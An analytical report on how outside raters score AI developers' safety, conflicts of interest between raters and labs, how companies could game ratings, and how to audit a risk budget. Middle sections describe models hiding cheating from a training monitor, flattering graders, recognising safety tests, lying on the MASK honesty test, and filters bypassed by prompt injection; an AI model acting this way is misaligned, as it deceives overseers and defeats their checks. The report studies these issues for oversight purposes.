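The clearest disagreement concerns Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rated them as well:

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | C | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | C | C- |

Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI gives no credit for safety research or model cards, which help Google DeepMind in other ratings. Meta's framework describes specific harm scenarios and commits in more detail to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary wording, such as that safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary".

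The last row of the table supports this explanation. When the Index's experts looked only at safety frameworks, they put the two companies one step apart, much as SaferAI put them one percentage point apart. The two raters still rank the companies in a different order, perhaps because the experts chose their own weights or because both companies had updated their frameworks. But they broadly agree that the written policies are similar in quality. Most of the gap in the overall grades comes from the other things the Index counts.

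Averaging the ratings therefore wouldn't give a company's "true" safety level. A regulator checking whether a company has made enforceable commitments would learn more from SaferAI's ratings, while someone deciding where to work might care more about the Index's governance grades. Neither rating would help much in choosing between two Gemini models.

Agreement between raters can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material. The Future of Life Institute's own experts grade safety frameworks, but they use SaferAI's indicators and draw on the evidence SaferAI collected. The Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research and the Center for AI Safety's benchmark results. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a commitment, the Institute's experts could easily miss it too.

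### Ties between raters and developers

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it later scored third, ahead of those from Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help in a footnote, and they publish the reasons for their scores, so readers can check whether they were too generous. Even so, a company has an advantage when the people who wrote the criteria help draft its framework.

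The connection also affects the peer ceiling. G42 scored 90% for having a management committee for AI risk, while the next best company scored 25%. It also scored highest for external audits. The governance ceiling, which is supposed to show what the industry has already achieved, is therefore high partly because of a document that SaferAI helped to produce.

Gray Swan is tied to OpenAI through its co-founder Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models have the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker. This isn't evidence that anyone altered the results, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy. But the test items are private, so outsiders can't simply rerun the tests. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December also mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark, which raises the question of what Meta contributed.

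The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a standard for judging such ties. Under its conditions, developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The letter addresses evaluators who work inside companies, but its conditions suit raters too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

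Raters can also have political aims. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers who share that goal may find the indicator reasonable, but for others it is partly a measure of agreement with the institute.

### Who uses the ratings

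Raters have several audiences in mind. Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models, according to InternetUA. Stelling and colleagues hope their scores will help campaigners argue for new rules and researchers find neglected problems, as well as serving the regulators, investors and business customers already mentioned.

There is much less evidence about who relies on these scores. The Index has had wide press coverage, and companies take some notice of it, since five answered its latest survey. SaferAI scores safety frameworks, which California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but a low score from SaferAI isn't a violation.

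Developers may find staff the hardest audience to ignore. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluations, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. An engineer with several job offers can turn down a company graded F. This plausibly influences managers, but none of the three ratings comes with data on how many engineers turn down jobs for this reason.

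### Whether ratings change conduct

The largest relevant study covers evaluations of models, not ratings of companies. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings of significant risk and searched for a public response from the company concerned, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response. It could document some uptake by policymakers for 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

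Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the share they ignored may be lower than 86%. The result is still discouraging for raters, because a specific flaw found in a named model gives engineers something to fix, while a D+ for governance is easier to dismiss. However, a bad grade may embarrass executives more than a technical report does.

Meta is the best candidate for a developer that improved because of its rating. Its grade rose from D to D+ between the two editions of the Index, and the experts welcomed its more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe when Meta and other companies updated their frameworks, so the law may have caused the improvement instead.

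Weakened commitments to pause are the strongest evidence that ratings have limited influence. The Future of Life Institute found that the four highest-ranked companies in the Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. They did this while outside bodies were grading them, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

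SaferAI recorded similar changes in the wording of frameworks. Between two versions, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to weigh its risks against those its competitors create. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria but caution that a weaker document doesn't necessarily mean weaker practice. They also credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for removing its pledge.

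Nobody can know whether the companies would have retreated further without the ratings. But a company loses little in the Index by weakening its safety framework. Safety frameworks are one of six domains, so a drop of a full letter grade there lowers the overall score by only 0.17 points. One expert complained that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic kept its overall C+ and still had the best grade for its framework. A ranking also puts little pressure on companies that weaken their commitments together, because they can all keep their places.

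Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, doesn't expect grades to be enough. When the winter 2025 edition came out, he told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation had let competition override safety precautions.

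## How a developer can raise its rating without reducing risk

A company can raise its rating by improving only the things a rater looks at, which is often cheaper than making its models safer and may leave the risk unchanged.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people have something to gain from raising it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975. Central banks had found monetary figures that moved with inflation and adopted them as targets, after which most of the figures stopped tracking inflation.

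Thomas and Uminsky also summarise a 2019 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who divide the law into four variants. Each can affect developer ratings:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The score contains errors, so the highest scores are partly luck | An investor picks the top-rated developer, whose graders happened to be generous |
| Extremal | The score follows the goal in the normal range but not at the extremes | Models that refuse more harmful requests are usually safer, but one that refuses every request gets a perfect score and is useless |
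| Causal | The score and the goal share a cause, so raising the score doesn't affect the goal | Careful companies tend to have a chief risk officer, so a careless company appoints one with no power to stop a release |
| Adversarial | People who know the scoring rule aim for the score | A company rewrites its safety framework to match a rater's published criteria and changes nothing else |

The regressional variant is closely related to the optimiser's curse. Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to be gaming the rating on purpose.

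### Why effort moves to the work that gets scored

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the worker moves effort to them from the rest. A teacher paid by exam results, for example, has a reason to spend less time on anything the exam leaves out. The model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output, since a fixed wage gives workers no reason to neglect the unmeasured tasks.

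Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems in training, but their formulas suit a company equally well. The company divides its effort as if each task had this weight:

Weight of a scored task = λr + (1 − λ)w

Weight of an unscored task = (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the task contributes to safety, r is how much the rater rewards it, and λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how far the company follows the rating instead of its own view of safety.

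Suppose a developer has 20 safety staff. Some write policies and reports, which a rater scores. The others monitor the company's AI agents, and the rater can't see this work. The output of each task is the square root of the number of people doing it, so each added person contributes less than the last. A unit of monitoring improves safety twice as much as a unit of documents, so the safety weight w is 2 for monitoring and 1 for documents.

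Without a rating, the best split is 4 people on documents and 16 on monitoring. Then a rater arrives and rewards documents with r = 3, and the company gives the rating half its attention (λ = 0.5). The weight on documents becomes (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 2, and the weight on monitoring becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The company now does best by reversing the split:

| | People on documents | People on monitoring | Rater's score | Total safety |
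| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rating | 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 + (2 × 4) = 10 |
| After the rating | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 + (2 × 2) = 8 |

The score doubles, but total safety falls by a fifth. Nobody has lied, and the documents are better. With its staff divided in the new proportions, the company would need more than 31 people to return to its original level of safety.

Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the evaluation omits part of what matters, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the budget is fixed. Real ratings always omit something. Whether a flawed rating is worth having depends largely on how it affects a company's total budget, which is less certain.

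### Policies that promise more than the company does

xAI's example shows how much a written policy can raise a score. In scores the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, xAI got 57% for setting a risk tolerance (stating how much risk it would accept), while Anthropic got 7%. Much of the difference came from xAI's use of numbers, such as its focus on events that could kill more than a hundred people.

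Anthropic scored higher than xAI on putting the tolerance into operation, by 36% to 18%. xAI got only 10% for its policy on halting development if safeguards fell short. Operation counted for 65% of the combined score and setting the tolerance for 35%, but xAI led by so much on setting the tolerance that it still beat Anthropic overall, by 31% to 26%.

The only framework xAI had published by then was a draft from February (xAI, 2025). The company expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development", so it didn't clearly cover any model that people could use. In the same month as the rating, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

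The draft suggested limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) later gave results for Grok 4 on the same tests:

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 65% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | 76% |
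| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in protocols) | 20% | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity) | 50% | 79% |

Grok 4 exceeded all six limits in xAI's draft, but this doesn't prove that xAI broke a promise. The company removes safeguards before it runs the tests, while the limits seem to apply to a model with safeguards in place. The company also presented every limit as an example it might change.

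xAI (2025) published the final framework on 20 August without any of the six limits. It also left out the draft's suggested limits on how strongly a model values power and resists changes to its values. The two numerical limits that remained were on how often a model lies in a test and how often it answers restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

Part of this change is defensible. A test of what a model knows doesn't show what it will tell a user, so a limit on its answers is more closely related to the harm. But xAI got credit in July for numerical limits that mostly disappeared within weeks. In their later review, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, so xAI's score had fallen by more than half from 57%. The missing limits may explain some of the fall, and stricter scoring may explain the rest.

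### Limits that are easy to meet

The limit on lying uses MASK, a public honesty test with 1,000 questions. A tester records what a model says under pressure to lie, then asks it in a separate, neutral setting to find out what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Under the August framework, xAI can release a model if the rate is below 50%.

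A model that lies on 49% of the questions therefore passes. xAI had proposed this figure in February, months before it released Grok 4, so it probably didn't choose the number to suit that model. These are the rates reported for its models since then:

| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | Original | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Original | 71.9% | No |
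| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Original | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | Original | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Original | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | Original | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified | 27% | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | "MASK-Rectified" | 0.67% | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | "MASK-Rectified" | 1.90% | Yes |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and the rest come from xAI.

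The clearest failure came six days after the final framework. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9%, but the company still released the model. xAI said the result didn't raise serious concerns because the model was for coding and it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also suggested that the rate might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer any query that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

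Those may be good reasons to worry less about the result, but the framework made no exception for coding models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out and adds that xAI didn't say whether the model met the other limit, on restricted questions. The Future of Life Institute calls xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure connects a breach to a release decision.

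Grok 4.1 passed so narrowly that the result is uncertain. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the measured rate by about three percentage points either way, so a measured 49% is compatible with a true rate above the 50% limit. If a model's true rate was exactly 50%, it would pass a single test about half the time, but a company that ran three tests with fresh questions and published the lowest rate would pass about seven times in eight. There is no evidence that xAI did this.

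The test had changed by the time of the later results, which look far better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes its version only as modified. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* explains that the new grading no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible, since an actor who reads a false line isn't lying. However, the fall from 27% to 0.67% combines any real improvement with the effect of more lenient grading. The results in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* cover only Grok 4.5 and 4.6, so readers can't separate the two effects. Running Grok 4.20 on the new version of the test would separate them.

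xAI has also weakened the limit itself. xAI (2025) kept it in the framework issued on 30 December, but the Grok 4.5 card treats the honesty result as something to track, with no pass or fail. xAI (2026), the framework that took effect on 30 June, sets no numerical limit in its sections on loss of control and on which risks the company will accept.

A limit can also be easy to meet because it doesn't specify the test conditions. xAI's other rule required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct requests about restricted biology and none about restricted chemistry, which is within the limit. When the tester used prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads, the filter missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests. The whole system may have done better, since the filter is only one of its safeguards.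 But the framework doesn't specify whether attacks count, so the company could claim to meet the limit based on direct requests alone.

### Training for the test and choosing the results

A developer can also raise a score by training its model on a benchmark's questions. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 popular benchmarks and found 57 ways they could mislead people. One is that developers train on test data, deliberately or by accident. Accidents happen easily because the web pages a company collects for training can include questions from public benchmarks.

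The AI Safety Index draws on several public benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, so a developer could raise its grade by improving its scores on them without reducing risk. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this in order to raise its grade.

Training that resembles the test without copying it is harder to judge. During training, xAI lowers a model's reward when another AI model flags its behaviour as undesirable, sometimes in environments built to provoke that behaviour. This may make the model more honest everywhere, or only in situations like those in training. xAI found that honesty training reduced lying in Grok 4.1, but in both settings the model still lied more on MASK than Grok 4 did.

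Companies can also run many tests and publish only the best results. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena measures which of two answers people prefer, not safety, but a company could do the same with a safety benchmark.

Because of the optimiser's curse, a developer could raise its rating by scoring many variants and reporting the best score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a typical error of 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high on average, even if the developer reports it accurately.

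A misleading result can also be an honest mistake. xAI admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that its earlier refusal results covered only English prompts, although the test was supposed to include six languages. A rater who read only the earlier cards would have credited xAI with more testing than it had done.

### Easy points and self-scored controls

Some indicators in the Index take little effort to satisfy, such as answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. If all ten information-sharing indicators counted equally, moving from F to A+ on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, which is small but more than Anthropic needed for a B-. Answering also gives the experts more evidence, which could improve the company's grades elsewhere.

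The institute can defend this indicator, because answering questions about whistleblowing or outside testing makes a company more transparent. But answering them takes a few employees a short time and doesn't make any model safer.

Teams that rate their own safeguards can improve their scores even more easily, by rating those safeguards generously. Under OWASP's formula for AI agents, changing a safeguard's rating from "weak" to "strong" cuts a flaw's score by a third. In NVIDIA's sample template, three controls reduce a score from 49 to 5. These examples show how much a generous rating could lower a score, but they aren't evidence that a team at either organisation has inflated one. An outside rater that accepts a company's own estimate of residual risk would have the same problem.

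### Gaming that nobody intends

A developer that sincerely tries to remove bad behaviour can end up with bad behaviour that is harder to detect. Hochberg compares this to natural selection. If a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, training discourages the kinds of cheating that the monitor detects well. Cheating that the monitor tends to miss is still rewarded, so it can become more common.

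Suppose a model cheats openly on 100 tasks out of 10,000 and the monitor catches 90 of them. After training with penalties, the model cheats on 80 tasks, but in ways the monitor catches only a tenth of the time, so the monitor raises 8 alarms. Alarms have fallen by 91%, but cheating has fallen by only 20%. A rater that counted alarms would give the company a much better grade.

Hochberg's main result comes from a mathematical model, but he also cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After long training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. In Hochberg's model, a penalty restores honest effort on tasks the AI system is confident it can solve, but leads to concealment on tasks it is less confident of solving honestly.

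Developers have responded to this risk differently. xAI lowers the reward for behaviour its judge dislikes. Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged for training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because it worries that penalising them would select for concealment. This keeps the monitors more trustworthy, but OpenAI continues to reward some behaviour it knows is bad.

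Training can also teach a model to please whoever grades it. Wang and Huang give the example of human raters who struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. Training on their ratings over-rewards pleasing answers, so the model learns to flatter. A developer could test for this tendency by teaching a model that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, then checking which it follows.

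A rating that relies on tests can be inaccurate, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader may behave well when it recognises a safety test and differently at work. In 9% of cases in xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. The company warns that the model could also have recognised tests without mentioning it.

### Measured cases from other fields

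In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 it tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating for the passenger's side, and some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side.

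In the 2000s, English hospitals had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency department, and others left patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in time, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were.

US states submitted sites for a national list of important sites, which the Department of Homeland Security used to help distribute grants. In 2006 the department's inspector general reported that Indiana had listed 8,591 sites and New York 5,687. The list included a petting zoo and a popcorn factory. Because the list affected grants, states had a reason to submit many sites, although vague instructions probably explain some of the padding.

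The hospital case is the closest to a developer scoring its own controls, because the people under pressure to meet the target also recorded the results. The car case resembles the worked example because in both, money goes to the part that gets tested.

### Ways to make gaming harder

Raters can keep test questions secret and change them often. McGregor and colleagues give benchmarks credit for withholding the answers and for stopping developers from running a test whenever they like. They estimate, from expert judgment, that the second precaution removes 70% of the chance that unlimited runs will spoil a benchmark. Their scoring system has the usual problem that people applying it disagree. When five people separately applied it to one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 possible safeguards.

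Secrecy stops outsiders from checking the results, as with Gray Swan's tracker. Frequent changes to the tests also make it hard to compare one year with the next, as with xAI's honesty scores. A rater can make comparison easier by running both the old and new tests for one edition.

Changing the test worked for cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a passenger-side rating, and in 2017 ten of the 13 midsize cars it tested earned the top grade. Carmakers already knew how to protect passengers, and the new rating gave them a reason to do it. AI developers may be slower to respond where nobody yet knows how to reduce the risk.

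Outside auditors can test whether a company does what it has written by checking a random sample of its claims. Suppose a company claims to meet 65 criteria and 10 of the claims are false. An auditor who checks five claims at random has a 58% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one of the 65 is false, the chance is 8%, so random checks are much better at catching widespread exaggeration than a single important lie.

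Few frameworks commit companies to checks like these. Seven of the twelve frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' review scored zero even for involving internal auditors, who would be employees. An audit of the documents also can't prevent the loss in the two-task example, because every document was true. An auditor would have to check whether the company had moved people away from work the rater doesn't score.

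Raters can give more weight to conduct than to documents. The Future of Life Institute does this in its risk assessment domain, where experts grade the tests a company has run rather than those it says it will run. The institute found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice.

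Scoring developers on their conduct can penalize them for being honest. Outsiders know that Grok Code Fast 1 broke xAI's limit only because xAI published both the limit and the result. If a rater deducts points for the breach, another company may decide not to publish its limits.

The sizes of the reward and the penalty therefore matter. Suppose a company earns 10 points for committing to a precise limit and loses 30 for breaking it. It can then expect to gain points by committing only if it thinks it has less than a one in three chance of breaking the limit. This discourages promises the company doubts it can keep, but it also encourages loose limits that are almost impossible to break, so the rater would have to give more points for stricter ones. The rater could also give some credit for disclosing a failure, much as Hochberg suggests rewarding a model for admitting that it can't solve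 a task.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, creates a similar incentive through its fines. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework. A company can reduce its chance of being fined by replacing "we will" with "we may", or a number with an adjective.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a large company. A developer whose model brings in $10 million a month would earn that back in about three days. Repeated violations or bad publicity could cost more.

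The law has had some effect on what companies write. xAI's August 2025 framework focused on risks of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In December, xAI adopted the law's broader definition of a catastrophe, which includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people and covers models that escape human control. Grok Code Fast 1 came out before the law took effect, so its release can't show whether fines deter a breach. xAI's June 2026 framework no longer states a numerical limit prominently, which suggests that a company may be able to avoid breaking a limit this way. There is no evidence that the law prompted this change.

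### Why an imperfect rating may still be worth having

The two-task example assumes the company would have employed 20 safety staff anyway. Suppose that without a rating it would have hired only five. It would have put one on documents and four on monitoring, for total safety of 1 + (2 × 2) = 5. If the rating embarrassed it into hiring 20 and it put 16 of them on documents, total safety would be 8. The rating would still have distorted the company's priorities, but it would have increased safety by 60%.

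Similarly, car manufacturers that strengthened only the driver's side left passengers exposed, but protected drivers better than before. A rater who can measure only half of a problem may still do some good, provided companies don't improve that half by neglecting the other.

Outsiders can also use a number in a framework to hold a company to account. xAI's 57% for risk tolerance overstated how seriously it would take its limits. But because its limit on lying was a number, anyone could compare it with the model's 71.9%. A company that had only vaguely promised honest models could have released the same model without visibly breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues similarly point out that an explicit tolerance makes it easier to see when a company has weakened its standards.

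This argument depends on how people use the rating. In the first version of the example, a regulator who saw the score double might conclude that safety had improved and cancel an inspection. The rating would then have led the developer to move staff away from monitoring and the regulator to drop a check that might have revealed the change. A rating that developers can game is easier to defend when it adds to other scrutiny than when it replaces it.

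### What evidence would show gaming

A score can rise because of gaming or real progress. One way to tell which is to measure the same trait with a test the developer hasn't trained for. xAI published two measures of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. On a well-known test from Anthropic, Grok 4 changed its answer to suit the user 7% of the time and Grok 4.20 did so 4% of the time. On xAI's own test, which compares a model's answers to users with opposite beliefs, the sycophancy rate fell only from 36% to 35%.

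Gaming the public test would produce a gap like this, but so would a real improvement in only one kind of sycophancy. The evidence for gaming would be stronger if the gap appeared across several traits, or if rephrasing the public questions made the improvement disappear. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the less flattering result.

A second monitor can help detect concealed cheating. In the earlier example, the training monitor raised 8 alarms about 80 cases of cheating. Suppose an independent monitor, which the developer never uses in training, can detect 60% of the concealed cases and so would raise 48 alarms. If the two monitors agreed before the training and differed this much afterwards, the developer should suspect that it had taught the model to avoid the first monitor. Hochberg proposes a similar test but warns that it works only if the developer knows how well each monitor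 detects cheating.

Results that cluster just inside a limit are another warning sign. Four of the six results for Grok models on the original version of MASK were between 43% and 49%, just below the limit of 50%. Six results are far too few to show a pattern, and a company that stops improving a model once it passes would produce the same cluster without cheating. With hundreds of results from many developers, a rater could check whether far more scores fall just below a limit than just above it.

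The most direct evidence would be internal company records, such as a message asking staff to rerun a test until the model passed, or a plan to move people from monitoring to writing documents before a rater's deadline. Outsiders rarely see such records, but a rater could ask each company how many times it ran a test, which versions of the model it tested and how many people it moved between teams during the year. An auditor could then check the answers against the company's logs.

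## Auditing an allocation and using more than one score

Company logs can show whether a developer did what it claimed. A reviewer can also check whether the developer's own scores justify its budget, using little more than the risk register and a spreadsheet.

Suppose a developer rates five risks, multiplies the ratings and divides $5.4 million in proportion to the scores:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Budget |
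| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack: attackers use the model against power grids or hospitals | 4 | 4 | 16 | $1.6 million |
| Scams: criminals use the model to defraud people | 5 | 3 | 15 | $1.5 million |
| Weapon: the model helps someone build a biological weapon | 2 | 5 | 10 | $1.0 million |
| Lost records: a coding agent destroys a large customer's data | 4 | 2 | 8 | $0.8 million |
| Escape: an agent gets out of the developer's control | 1 | 5 | 5 | $0.5 million |

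The likelihood levels run from below 0.01% a year at level 1 to above 10% at level 5, and each covers a tenfold range. The severity levels run from below $1 million to above $1 trillion, and each covers a hundredfold range. Each death counts as $10 million.

### Changing the ratings and the rule

The reviewer first changes one rating at a time, up or down by one level, and recalculates the scores after each change. This register allows 16 such changes. Cyberattack and scams stay in the top three after all of them. The weapon, which ranks third, falls below lost records after two of the changes and ties with lost records or escape after three others. The reviewer should therefore ask first for the evidence behind the ratings for the weapon, lost records and escape.

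The second step keeps the original ratings and changes the formula:

| Rule | Cyberattack | Scams | Weapon | Lost records | Escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 16 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Likelihood plus twice severity | 12 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The third rule fits this scale best, because one step of severity counts as much as two steps of likelihood. Lost records ranks in the bottom two under every rule, counting ties, so its low rank doesn't depend on the formula. Escape ranks last under the product but ties for first under the maximum, so its small budget results from the developer's decision to multiply.

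### Replacing levels with ranges

Next, the reviewer asks the assessors for the numbers behind their ratings. For each uncertain quantity, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. A spreadsheet then draws a value at random from each range, calculates the yearly harm and repeats this thousands of times, which is called a Monte Carlo simulation. These results use lognormal distributions, which suit quantities that could be wrong by a multiple:

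| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Average yearly harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon | 0.005% to 0.5% | $2 trillion | $2,660 million |
| Escape | 0.0005% to 0.05% | $6 trillion | $800 million |
| Cyberattack | 1% to 9% | $20 billion | $750 million |
| Scams | Certain | $100 million to $400 million | $220 million |
| Lost records | 1.7% to 15% | $80 million | $5 million |

The range for the weapon spans three likelihood levels, which its rating of 2 did not show. The weapon does more harm than cyberattack in only 63% of the draws, and escape does more than scams in 61%. Lost records comes last in over 99%, so the team can be confident that it belongs at the bottom of the list, but not about the order of the other four.

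Cyberattack does more harm than escape in 67% of the draws, but escape has the higher average because it does so much harm in its few worst draws. A reviewer should report both figures, because a reader who sees only the average may conclude that escape is usually the bigger problem.

A simulation also shows where better evidence would help. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking how much the result changes when one input varies. If a large change in an input barely affects the ranking, an error in that input matters less, and the team can spend its time on another input.

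### Listing what the register leaves out

None of these checks can find a risk that the team never listed, so the reviewer compares the register with outside lists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six AI risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. The register omits the last three and covers only biological weapons from the first.

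Some of these omissions may be reasonable. The reviewer should record who left out each risk, why, and what evidence would justify adding it back. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that has developers publish, with each model, their reasons for including or excluding risks. It also requires an analysis of harmful manipulation, which this register covers only for scams.

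Jackson and colleagues warn that a risk model covering only some scenarios gives a lower bound on total risk. The developer therefore can't present the sum of the five averages, about $4.4 billion a year, as the most harm its model is likely to do.

### Comparing spending with risk reduction

The last step is to ask what each part of the budget will achieve. Suppose the five teams make these claims:

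| Risk | Budget | Claimed fall in yearly harm | Fall per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | $1.6 million | $48 million | $30 |
| Weapon | $1.0 million | $25 million | $25 |
| Scams | $1.5 million | $30 million | $20 |
| Escape | $0.5 million | $4 million | $8 |
| Lost records | $0.8 million | $2 million | $2.50 |

The lost-records team would remove 40% of its own risk, by far the largest proportion of any team, but it takes 15% of the budget and contributes 2% of the total risk reduction.

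The reviewer can now rank the risks in four ways. The tail column uses the yearly chance of more than $100 billion in harm, equivalent to 10,000 deaths. That chance is about 1 in 750 for the weapon and 1 in 7,500 for escape. It is 1 in 2,700 for cyberattack, assuming one attack in a hundred is that destructive.

| Risk | Product score | Average yearly harm | Catastrophic tail | Fall per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
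| Cyberattack | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weapon | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scams | 2 | 4 | 4 (tied) | 3 |
| Escape | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lost records | 4 | 5 | 4 (tied) | 5 |

Only cyberattack and the weapon are in the top three in all four rankings. Together they get $2.6 million, just under half of the budget.

The developer shouldn't cancel all of the rest. Scams ranks low on total harm and on the tail, but each dollar spent there removes $20 of harm, so it should keep its funding. Escape is a large risk that the team doesn't know how to reduce, which is a reason to fund research and testing before more safeguards. Lost records is outside the top three on every ranking. If its $0.8 million went to the weapon team and removed as much harm per dollar as that team's existing budget, it would remove $20 million of harm instead of $2 million.

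The weapon's rank is also less certain than the table suggests. Each dollar spent removes only about 94 cents of harm if the chance of an attack is at the bottom of its range, and $94 if it is at the top. The reviewer should therefore ask for a better estimate of that chance before recommending a large transfer.

### Tables and trees without arithmetic

A team that doesn't want to defend a formula can replace it with a lookup table. The American and German car industry bodies did this in 2019, when they published a joint handbook that dropped the risk priority number. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but look up the combination in a table that assigns a high, medium or low action priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection.

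A failure rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection had a risk priority number of 80. One rated 5 on all three had 125, so it ranked higher. In the new table, the failure rated 10 for severity is high priority and the other is low. When a failure is high priority, the team must either improve its controls or write down why the existing ones are good enough.

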